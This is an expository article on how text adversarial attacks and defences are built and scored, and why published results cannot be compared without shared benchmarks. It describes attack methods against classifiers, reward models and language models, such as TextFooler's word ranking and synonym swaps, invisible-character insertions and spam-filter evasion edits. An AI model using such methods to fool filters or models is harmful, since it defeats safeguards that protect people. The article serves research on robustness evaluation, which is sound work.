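# The lack of shared benchmarks for text adversarial attacks and defences, and what it does to comparisons of published results

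## How text attacks work and how they are scored

A text adversarial attack changes a piece of text so that a language system makes a mistake a human reader would not. For example, changing one word in a positive film review can make a sentiment classifier label it negative. The system under attack, called the victim model, may be a classifier, a translation system, a question-answering system or a large language model. Researchers attack these systems partly because malicious people might, and partly because the failures help them understand and improve the systems. Other researchers build defences meant to stop such attacks from working.

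Papers on attacks and papers on defences both report their results as percentages, but these percentages often cannot be compared across papers. The papers share no benchmark, and they test different models on different texts under different rules. Knowing what an attack consists of makes clear how much these choices matter.

### Why "too small to see" does not carry over to text

The idea came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could add a "hardly perceptible" pattern to a photograph and make a neural network misclassify it. They named the results adversarial examples. To a computer an image x is a grid of numbers, so they could look for the smallest pattern r that pushes the classifier f to a chosen wrong label l:

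minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1.

In one batch, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, at an average distortion of about 0.0065. A picture changed that little clearly still shows its original subject.

Text can't be changed in imperceptibly small steps. An attacker can't move a word slightly from "good" towards "great", and a swapped letter or word is visible to the reader. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write that two different sequences of text "are never entirely indistinguishable". The exception is a change to the underlying characters that leaves the displayed text looking the same. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) made such changes by inserting invisible characters, look-alike letters and codes that reorder or delete neighbouring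 characters. One insertion significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them.

Every other attack needs a substitute for the rule that a change must be too small to see. Some authors accept a text that looks much the same, with a few characters altered, and others accept one that means much the same. Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rule and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the rule on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the rule on grammar. A version full of misspellings differs from the original in too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader would suspect tampering. Most of these rules are matters of degree, so each author has to choose a threshold.

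### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the open-source toolkit of the same name, divides any attack into four parts. The goal determines, from the victim model's output, whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation is the kind of change the attack may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints are the rules a changed text must satisfy to be allowed. The search method looks through the allowed texts for one that meets the goal.

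An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "business" for a sports story. Attacks on systems that write text need other goals, because those systems don't output labels. An attack on a machine translation system, for example, may aim to change every word of the translation.

The table splits five attacks this way, following TextAttack's documentation. TextFooler and HotFlip are discussed below. DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, GeneticAttack combines altered texts over several rounds and keeps the most effective ones, and Seq2Sick targets translation systems.

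| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | any wrong label | synonym swap | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, most important words first |
| GeneticAttack | any wrong label | synonym swap | word similarity, share of words changed, fluency | genetic algorithm |
| HotFlip (word version) | any wrong label | word swap chosen by gradient | word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | beam search |
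| DeepWordBug | any wrong label, or a chosen one | inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters | number of character edits | greedy, most important words first |
| Seq2Sick | no word of the old output left | synonym swap | none beyond a ban on changing function words | greedy, most important words first |

TextFooler and GeneticAttack take their synonyms from the same kind of source but use different constraints and search methods. If one scores higher, readers can't tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

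### One attack on a short review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that many later papers use for comparison. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that much of this literature attacks, classifies the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence.

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, queries the victim model again and notes how far the confidence in the correct label falls:

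I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here X is the review, Y is the correct label and F_Y is the model's confidence in that label. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the increase in the model's confidence in the new label. The attack then discards function words such as "by" and "the", leaving "perfect", "performance" and "actor".

The attack now lists up to 50 substitutes for the top word, "perfect". It finds them in a word embedding, a table that turns each word into a string of numbers so that related words lie close together. This one also pushes synonyms together and antonyms apart. The attack keeps a substitute only if it is the same part of speech as the original and the new sentence is similar enough to the old one. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model, measures that similarity by turning each whole sentence into numbers that can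 be compared.

The attack then queries the victim model with the surviving substitutes. If any of them flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one among those that is most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words. Here it succeeds with "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labels negative with 100% confidence. The attack could have used at most 156 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and 50 for each of three words.

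On MR, a standard set of short film reviews, Jin and colleagues' synonym attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When they chose the words at random but changed the same share of them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the attack's sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy to 6.2%. The same synonym attack on the same model and dataset can therefore leave accuracy at 6%, 12% or 68%, depending on its search method and constraints.

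Even a single well-known attack can have different constraints in its paper and its code. The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute. TextAttack's version uses 0.5, as does the program released with the paper, according to a comment in TextAttack's code. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence-similarity check for texts shorter than fifteen words.

### The search space

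The transformation and the constraints together fix which texts an attack may consider at all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write this search space as

S(x) = {T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) holds for every j}

x is the original text, and T(x) is a text that the transformation can make from it. Each C_j is a constraint, a test that compares the original with the changed text and returns true or false. The colon means "such that", and the index j runs through all the constraints, so S(x) contains only the changed texts that pass every test. An attack succeeds when its search method finds a text in S(x) that meets the goal.

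The number of possible changed texts grows very fast with the number of words that can be changed. If a text has W such words, and each can stay as it is or be replaced by one of K substitutes, there are (K + 1)^W − 1 changed texts before the constraints remove any. With 50 substitutes per word, three changeable words give 132,650 changed texts. Twenty give more than 10^34, which is too many for any attacker to test by querying a model.

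Search methods avoid this. A greedy search that ranks the words first, as TextFooler does, needs a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Beam search keeps several promising versions at once and extends each, and the number of queries it needs rises with the square of the length.

Yoo and colleagues point out that loosening a constraint raises an attack's success rate even when the search has not improved, because S(x) then includes more texts, some of which will fool the model. This matters for every comparison of attacks.

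### Levels of change and levels of access

Surveys usually sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) mainly changes characters. In a news item about Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", it changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's label switched from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). The median accuracy of human annotators on such altered texts fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

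Changing whole words is riskier because it can change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they set strict rules on similarity and part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps per text fooled the model on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Sentence-level attacks rewrite or add longer stretches of text. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained to rephrase a sentence in a specified syntactic form. Other sentence-level attacks insert an extra sentence that does not change the correct answer (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*).

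Attackers also differ in how much they can see of the victim model. In the white-box setting, they have access to its internals. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate how each possible change would affect the model's error, so it can find the best single flip with one forward and one backward pass. In the black-box setting, attackers can only submit texts and see the outputs. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the model's confidence scores to rank words. In a stricter version of this setting, the model returns only the label, so TextFooler's ranking method does not work. *PivotAttack* (2026) works under that restriction, and its victims include large language models.

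### Defences

Most defences fall into four families, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs, which are either real altered texts or worst-case shifts in the model's internal representation of a text. Regularisation changes the training objective, for example by penalising overconfident predictions. Certified methods prove that no permitted change can flip a given prediction. Detection methods try to catch altered texts, and often to correct them, before they do harm.

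Interval bound propagation, a certified defence, computes the highest and lowest outputs that the allowed word substitutions could produce (*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, 2025). If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no attack limited to those substitutions can succeed. The guarantee does not cover other substitutions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that all but one of the certified methods they reviewed assume that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. Detection is also limited, since a spell-checker can repair "mooP" but will not flag a correctly spelled word such as "spotless".

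### The scores

Four measures recur in this literature, and a small run in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows how the first three are related. The victim model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, classifying 200 film reviews. It classified 157 correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy was 157/200, or 78.5%. DeepWordBug then attacked those 157 reviews and skipped the 43 that the model had already misclassified. It fooled the model on 128, an attack success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%.

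With this way of counting, any two of the numbers determine the third:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The same success rate can therefore leave models with different accuracies under attack. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time, a model with 95% clean accuracy falls to 19%, and one with 75% falls to 15%. Attack papers tend to emphasize the success rate, which is the less consistent of the two measures because what counts as an attempt or a success varies between papers.

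Clean accuracy has to appear beside either figure. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) left small generative models such as Llama3-8B out of its comparison of defences because they did worse than BERT on the unchanged texts. Wang and Lin thought it misleading to report how well a model resists attack without saying that it was poor to begin with.

The fourth number is the query count, the average number of times the attack queries the victim model for one text. In the run above it was 32.7. An attacker wants it low, and a defender can read a high count as a sign that the model is hard to fool. Many papers also cap this number with a query budget, and the budgets vary widely. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word of input, about 2,200 for an average news item in their data. *PivotAttack* reports one set of results with a limit of 100 queries per text. In one comparison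 under that limit, its success rate was 51.5% on MR and 12.9% on Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews average about 150 words, against 20 for MR, so the same budget is probably much more restrictive on Yelp, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

A defence can also look stronger than it is when the attack has a small search budget. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a document-ranking model with an adversarially trained version of it. Against a small beam search, the training seemed to cut the attack success rate sharply, a result the paper calls "a false sense of robustness". The benefit looked much smaller when the search kept twice as many candidate texts, tried twice as many variants of each and ran for up to four times as many steps.

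A shared benchmark would standardise these choices instead of leaving them to individual authors. It would specify which texts to use from which dataset, and which trained copies of the victim models to attack, with those copies available for anyone to download. It would also set the permitted transformations, the constraints and their thresholds, the attacker's access, the query budget, and the scoring rules, including which texts go into the denominator and what counts as a success.

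## What literature reviews found about datasets and victim models

Two early reviews of text attacks and defences pointed out that the field had no shared benchmark, and concluded that this makes methods hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, gathered 47 papers, and a later revision covers work up to the end of November 2019. Forty-three of the 47 concern attacks, three concern testing or verification, and only one specialises in defence. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, wrote that whenever a new attack appears, "researchers use different classifiers and datasets as there is no benchmark".

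### The counts

Huq and Pervin listed the datasets that attack papers had used for each task:

| Task | Datasets | Number of datasets | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | IMDB, SST-2, MR, AG News, Yelp reviews, DBpedia, Amazon reviews, TREC07p, Enron spam | 9 | 7 |
| Machine translation | TED talks (IWSLT 2016), LDC, NIST, WMT'14 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural language inference | SNLI | 1 | 3 |
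| Question answering | SQuAD, MovieQA | 2 | 2 |

Nine datasets for seven papers is a lot, though a high count isn't bad in itself. One thorough paper can raise it alone, and it gives later authors more chances to test on a dataset already in use. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, tested their attack DeepWordBug on eight datasets. But papers in this field share few datasets. Wang and colleagues' tables list twenty datasets used by twelve works, and fourteen of the twenty are listed for only one work. IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, is the most widely shared, used by five works.

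The three papers in the inference row all used the SNLI dataset, but they did not share a victim model. One attacked a network from a public code repository, and another attacked an LSTM and a TreeLSTM, a variant that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence. Wang and colleagues also list a second inference dataset, MultiNLI.

For classification, Wang and colleagues recorded the victim models of ten attacks. The models include logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), convolutional networks (CNNs) that read words or characters, and several kinds of recurrent network, such as LSTMs. None is BERT. Models listed under the same name can also differ. Three of these models appear in the review as "LSTM". For one, the review points to an online tutorial, and for another, to an example script from the programming library Keras. The third, used by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues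 (2018) in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, had 1,024 units and started its training from the weights of a language model.

### A ranking built from published figures

Wang and colleagues also tried to work out which attack was best. They chose two datasets that several papers had used, IMDB and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries sorted by topic), and collected the success rates reported in those papers, without running new attacks.

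The methods they compared include TextBugger, which changes both characters and words, and Sato and colleagues' iAdv-Text. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, replace, insert and delete single words. Gong and others search among the vectors that represent words, and Text-fool inserts, alters or removes phrases.

| Dataset | Attack | Access | Goal | Victim model | Success rate listed |
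|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GeneticAttack | black-box | targeted | LSTM | 97% |
| IMDB | iAdv-Text | white-box | untargeted | LSTM | 93.92% |
| IMDB | TextBugger | white-box | untargeted | character CNN | 86.7% |
| IMDB | Gong and others | white-box | targeted | CNN | 86.66% |
| IMDB | Samanta and Mehta | white-box | untargeted | CNN | 67.45% |
| DBpedia | iAdv-Text | white-box | untargeted | LSTM | 99.01% |
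| DBpedia | Text-fool | white-box | targeted | character CNN | 84.7% |
| DBpedia | DeepWordBug | black-box | untargeted | LSTM | 74.32% |

From these figures they concluded that white-box attacks generally do better than black-box ones, with the exception of GeneticAttack, and that the attacks they classed as optimisation-based (GeneticAttack, iAdv-Text and Gong's method) are far better than the rest.

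The two iAdv-Text figures, however, seem to be accuracy on unaltered test texts and are almost certainly not attack results. Sato and colleagues proposed a way of training classifiers and measured the trained classifier's error rate on unaltered texts, which was 6.08% on IMDB and 0.99% on DBpedia. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives exactly the 93.92% and 99.01% in the table, which the review listed as attack success.

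The 67.45% for Samanta and Mehta has a similar origin. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.55%, and 100 minus 32.55 is 67.45. But the classifier was right on only 74.53% of the reviews before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of the errors. Samanta and Mehta report converting 90.64% of the test reviews. That figure would move them from last place on IMDB to second, once iAdv-Text is removed. The two figures probably differ because their method tries to flip whatever label the model first gave. If that label was wrong, a successful flip corrects it and raises the accuracy.

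Other entries depend on which result the reviewers chose. Where a paper had tested several models or both levels of access, they "only list a good one for comparison". For TextBugger they listed 86.7%, against a character-level CNN. *TextBugger* (2018) also reports 95.2% on IMDB against logistic regression. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020), which used TextBugger as a baseline, reports 90.5% for it on IMDB.

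Neither conclusion holds without the iAdv-Text figures. On IMDB, the only black-box attack then beats every white-box one. On DBpedia, no optimisation attack remains, and one white-box attack leads one black-box attack by ten points, but the two had different goals and were tested on different victim models. These results don't show that black-box attacks are stronger either. An attacker with full access to a model can always run a black-box attack on it, so the best white-box attack can't do worse on the same model under the same rules. The order in the table depends heavily on what each team tested.

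Wang and colleagues named the lack of a benchmark as a main shortcoming of the field, and noted that the same attack gives different results on different datasets. They also took adversarial texts from nine of the papers and submitted them to ParallelDots, a sentiment analysis service. Most of the texts failed to fool it, though the review gives no count. A text that fools one classifier may not fool another, so a success rate depends on the victim model as well as the attack.

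A review can show that papers differ, but not how much the differences affect comparisons between them. If attacks ranked in the same order on nine datasets, using all nine would do little harm. Even a single shared dataset would help little if every paper set its own constraints. Measuring the effect of these differences requires changing one choice at a time and rerunning the attacks, which neither review did.

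### Reasons the papers give

Some methods suit only certain data. Samanta and Mehta wrote that theirs works best on datasets whose classes have sub-categories, such as film genres. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film, and a sentiment classifier that ignores genre treats the word the same way in both. Their attack exploits this by substituting genre-specific words. They looked up each film's genre in IMDB and kept only the reviews of action films, comedies and dramas. Without the genre words, the share of reviews they could convert fell from 90.64% to 42.76%. On a dataset without such categories, the attack would lose these words, which account for about half of its success.

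The purpose of an attack also shapes the choice of data and the rules for what counts as a valid attack. *ReinforceBug* (2021) covers emails, tweets and toxic comments, where an attacker is probably trying to get past a filter. A phishing email with a broken link is useless to its sender, so the paper checks how many web addresses each attack alters. TextBugger altered 97.67% of those in the Twitter data, and the paper calls its success rate an overestimation for this and other reasons. Sato and colleagues wanted to see what a model had learned, and one of their tasks was detecting grammatical errors. When they changed "choose" to "choosing" in the faulty phrase "having choose such good places", the model missed the error. The change counts as a valid attack only because the new text is still ungrammatical, whereas many other attacks require the new text to be grammatical.

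Long texts are expensive to attack. *TextDecepter* (2020), an attack that sees only the predicted label, needs roughly six to ten queries per word of input. At the paper's average of 215 words for an IMDB review, that comes to between 1,290 and 2,150 queries, against 120 to 200 for a 20-word review from MR. Authors economise in different ways:

- *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) limits IMDB reviews to 600 words.
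- *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* attacks 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset, and gives the computational cost as the reason.
- Samanta and Mehta found it too slow to delete each word of a long text in turn, so they estimated each word's importance from the gradient.

The third of these savings also changes the access an attacker needs, because only someone who can see inside the model can compute its gradient.

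Many authors copy an earlier paper's setup and say why. Sato and colleagues followed earlier model configurations "to fairly compare" their methods with previous ones. *FastWordBug* (2020) takes its LSTM from Gao and colleagues. *Bridging Robustness* uses 500 IMDB reviews in one comparison, instead of its usual 1,000, to match an earlier defence. Copying is sensible for each paper and makes results easier to compare within a line of work, but it also preserves the differences between lines.

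Reprogrammed methods rarely match the originals exactly, either. When Sato and colleagues reprogrammed an earlier training method, its error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews was 6.12%, where the original paper had 6.21%. Their own method scored 6.08%, so its gain over the old method was smaller than the difference between the two versions of the old one. Samanta and Mehta warned that their version of Text-fool might not be exact because the original description left out details. It turned only 0.64% of their IMDB reviews into adversarial examples, while Wang and colleagues list Text-fool at 84.7% on DBpedia. The datasets and victim models also differ, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the reprogramming.

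### Reasons that have to be inferred

Other explanations are plausible, but these papers don't offer them as reasons for their choices.

Whether a victim model takes characters or words as input affects which attacks can be run on it and how well they work. HotFlip in its main form uses the gradient for each character, so it needs a character-level model. iAdv-Text shifts the representations of whole words, so it needs a word-level model. Black-box attacks can run on either, but their effect varies. DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by 68% on average for a word-level LSTM and by 48% for a character-level CNN. A likely reason is that a misspelled word is usually missing from a word-level model's vocabulary, so the model loses the whole word, while a character-level model still gets most of the letters. A paper that tests misspellings only on word-level models will therefore tend to report a stronger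 attack than one that also tests character-level models.

BERT became the usual victim model after its release, which made sense since researchers want to study the models people use. But older results against word-level LSTMs are a poor guide to how the same attacks would do against BERT, because BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments in its vocabulary. The change was gradual. *FastWordBug* still used a CNN and an LSTM in 2020, after Jin and colleagues had attacked BERT with TextFooler.

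Licences probably explain little of the variety in datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, AG News is free for any non-commercial use, and Yelp provides its reviews for academic projects. Terms like these might put off a company's researchers, but they don't stop university authors from using the data.

Finally, authors have an incentive to report high success. A new attack is easier to publish if it beats the old ones, and authors choose the data, the victim model and often the version of the rival attack they run. The evidence that this incentive affects their choices is indirect. The *TextBugger* paper reports its 95.2% success rate beside baselines that reach no more than 42%, and a reader can't tell whether those baselines were as carefully tuned. The gap could equally mean that the new attack is better. *ReinforceBug*, by contrast, reports a success rate 15% lower than TextBugger's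 on average, and argues that the lower figure is more honest because its attack respects stricter constraints. Published figures alone can't show how far the incentive has influenced anyone's choices.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers differ as much as the older ones. The first proposes a defence against word substitution. The second trains models that score texts, including rerankers, which reorder search results, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. The third is *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer call an educational study of a spam filter.

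| Paper | Data | Victim models | Attacks | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Robustness* (2025) | IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | CNN, two-way LSTM, S4, BERT | GeneticAttack, PWWS, PSO, TextFooler | 1,000 per dataset; 500 in one comparison |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* (2026) | TREC-DL19 and DL20 (web search), RewardBench 2 (chatbot answers) | search model built on BERT, Qwen3-0.6B reranker, Llama-3.2-3B reward model | simple character and word edits, HotFlip swaps, swaps proposed by a language model, inserted text | for the edits and swaps, three irrelevant passages per query or three rejected answers for each of 100 prompts |
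| Hummel and colleagues (2026) | SMS Spam Collection | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | fixed character swaps, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase | a small set of spam messages |

The three papers have no dataset in common. All of them include a relative of BERT, but the models were trained for different tasks. *PivotAttack*, also from 2026, is closer to the older literature in reporting results on MR and Yelp reviews, but it adds large language models as victims. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a common standard.

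There is some agreement within narrower groups. The *Bridging Robustness* paper compares its defence with eleven others on one combination of dataset, model and attack (IMDB, BERT and TextFooler). Even so, its rules for substituting words vary by model. For BERT it keeps TextFooler's default settings, which allow up to 50 substitutes per word. For the CNN and the LSTM it follows different earlier work and allows only the eight nearest words within a fixed distance. The paper is also the first to test S4, a newer kind of sequence model, against such attacks, so it had no earlier results to compare with, a problem researchers face whenever they move to a new kind of model.

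*Unifying Adversarial Robustness* describes research on the robustness of language models as "fragmented across applications and attacks". To address this, it tests several kinds of model against the same families of attack. To build its reward-model test set, it drops every prompt on which any of the models under study already prefers a rejected answer, then draws 100 from the rest. But another team that applied the same rule to different models would probably get different prompts, unless it reused the original 100.

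Hummel and colleagues found that their DistilBERT filter reclassified none of their altered spam messages as legitimate. This does not show that the filter is more robust than BERT, which had steep losses under TextFooler, because they did not search for changes that would fool the model. They applied the same kinds of edit in a set order, such as writing "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer" or adding "Thanks for your time." at the end. They describe the experiment as a controlled robustness evaluation and not an automated attack, but a later review that copies only the result into a table would omit that distinction.

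## How classification, translation, inference and question answering differ

Datasets vary partly because the tasks differ. A film review has a label, a translation has none, and the answer to a question may be two words in the middle of a paragraph. Attackers therefore change different things, keep different things fixed and measure success differently from task to task.

### Classification

Classification is the easiest task to score. The attacker may change almost any word, the correct label must stay the same, and the attack succeeds if the predicted label changes. The texts vary a great deal in length, as the datasets that Jin and colleagues attacked show:

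| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | whole news articles | real, fake | 885 |
| IMDB | whole film reviews | positive, negative | 215 |
| Yelp | reviews of businesses | positive, negative | 152 |
| AG News | title and description of a news item | world, sports, business, science and technology | 43 |
| MR | single sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 20 |

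SST-2, another common choice, also consists of single sentences from film reviews with a positive or negative label.

These lengths make a percentage of changed words hard to interpret. To fool BERT, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words on IMDB, or about thirteen words in an average review, and 16.7% on MR, or about three words in a sentence. A 20% limit on changed words likewise allows 43 swaps in an average IMDB review and four in an MR sentence. Some authors also shorten the reviews. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), who introduced GeneticAttack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, give an average of 229 words for IMDB but limited the reviews to 100 words in their experiments.

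The number of labels also matters. With only two, each input has only one wrong label, so a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one. Wang and colleagues listed GeneticAttack as targeted and TextBugger as untargeted in their ranking on IMDB, but the distinction has no effect there because IMDB has two labels. It would matter on AG News, which has four.

Word substitutions are also less likely to change the correct label in some datasets than in others. The Yelp dataset labels reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and it leaves out the lukewarm three-star reviews. Replacing one adjective with a weaker synonym is unlikely to change the correct label of a long, clearly favourable review, but in a twenty-word MR sentence that adjective may be the only word that expresses an opinion. News topic labels are probably even harder to change, because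 a report on a football match usually contains several words that identify the topic.

A single success rate for attacks on a filter may overstate the threat when it pools both directions of error. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier mistake real news for fake, but much harder to make it mistake fake news for real, which is what someone spreading fake news needs. Likewise, with spam datasets such as Enron Spam and TREC07p, a spammer gains little when a filter blocks somebody else's legitimate email. Averages over several datasets have a similar weakness. The average drop that Gao and colleagues report for DeepWordBug pools sentiment analysis, spam detection and other tasks, and a different mix would have given a different average.

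Some filters return a score instead of a label. Huq and Pervin describe an attack on Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. The attackers lowered the toxicity score by putting a dot or a space inside toxic words, or by swapping two letters. To report a success rate for such an attack, researchers have to decide how far the score must fall to count as a success.

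### Inference

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs derived from image captions. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs of more complex sentences from a wider range of sources, including transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports.

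Attack papers usually treat inference as a classification task, and TextFooler runs on it the same way it runs on reviews. But an inference label describes how two sentences relate, and a synonym that would be harmless in a review can change that relation. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", so the correct label is entailment. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral, because the kid in the premise might be a boy. A model that answers "neutral" is then right, but the attack still counts as a success.

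The same swap in the premise would preserve the entailment, because if a girl is running, then a kid is running. In simple sentences like these, an attacker can make the premise more specific or the hypothesis more general without breaking an entailment, but the opposite changes can break it. Whether a synonym is safe therefore depends on which sentence the attack edits. The usual word-similarity constraint can't capture this, because it gives "kid" and "girl" the same score whichever word replaces the other.

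In practice the attacks edit the hypothesis. Alzantot and colleagues allowed no changes to the premise, and the version of their attack in the toolkit by Morris and colleagues doesn't change it either. The examples that Jin and colleagues print change only the hypothesis. An SNLI hypothesis averages eight or nine words, so the attacker has very little text to work with.

Alzantot and colleagues let GeneticAttack change up to 20% of the words in an IMDB review and 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis. That allows 20 swaps in a 100-word review but only two in a nine-word hypothesis. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the SNLI pairs, a gap that Alzantot and colleagues attribute to sentence length. The goal was also harder on SNLI, where the attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, and a change to neutral did not count.

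In one of their successful examples, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, and the model's answer went from entailment, at 86% confidence, to contradiction, at 43%. The model could choose contradiction at 43% because the dataset has three labels. With two labels, the wrong label would have needed more than 50%.

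Jin and colleagues later compared the 70% figure with TextFooler's 95.8% on SNLI. The two attacks had different target models, although Jin and colleagues describe them as the same. Alzantot and colleagues had published the 70% figure for a simple network that adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence, while TextFooler attacked InferSent, a separately developed sentence encoder. TextFooler could also count a change to any wrong label as a success and had no limit on the share of words it changed. The 26-point gap therefore reflects differences in the target model, the goal and the constraints as well as in the attacks themselves.

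Running GeneticAttack from the toolkit would not resolve this either, because its default settings differ from those of the original SNLI experiment. The defaults count any wrong label as a success, which makes the attack easier, but limit changes to 20% of the words, which makes it harder.

Another approach is to choose words because they affect the answer. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) presents a test set that requires only simple knowledge of words. The sentences are simpler than SNLI's and introduce no new vocabulary, but the best systems of the time did poorly. A low score suggests that a system doesn't know how certain words relate. Low accuracy under TextFooler, by contrast, is supposed to mean that the system reacted to a change that didn't matter, which is true only if the correct label stayed the same.

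### Translation

Translation has no label to flip, so most translation papers measure how far the output's BLEU score falls. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that the output shares with a human reference translation, penalises outputs that are too short, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Only exact matches count, so even a correct synonym loses points. No BLEU score separates right translations from wrong ones, so a paper that uses BLEU reports a drop in quality rather than a success rate.

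In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated TED talk transcripts, prepared for the 2016 translation workshop IWSLT, from French, German and Czech into English. They put errors into as many words as they could and measured the effect on translation quality, rather than searching for changes that would fool a particular model. Some errors were artificial, such as two swapped letters or a slip to a neighbouring key. Others were real mistakes they had collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. The table gives BLEU scores for one of their three systems, which builds each word's representation from its characters.

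| Source language | No errors | Two letters swapped | Keyboard slip | All letters shuffled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
| German | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| Czech | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 | 10.20 |

Natural errors seem to do the least damage, but they also affected fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk had a recorded mistake for only 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts, while the keyboard slips affected every word. The table therefore can't show which kind of error does more harm per word.

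Comparisons also depend on whether the drop is given in points or as a share of the score without errors. Natural errors lower the French score by 59% and the Czech score by 61%, but in points the drops are 25 and 16, which makes French look much more fragile.

When Belinkov and Bisk ran the French text with natural errors through Google Translate, BLEU fell from 43.3 to 16.7. Correcting the spelling before translation raised it only to 21.4. For Czech, the spell-checker made the result slightly worse.

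*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used the same workshop data but varied the probability that a word would receive a natural error. Training on artificial errors helped significantly when the test text contained many misspellings. A drop in BLEU therefore needs to be reported with the error rate, even when the corpus and the kind of error are the same.

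#### The same talks, a different test

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, extended HotFlip's gradient method to translation. They used the same TED talks and three language pairs as Belinkov and Bisk, and attacked the same kind of character-based network. They also generated errors with Belinkov and Bisk's script, so the two papers should be about as comparable as any in this field.

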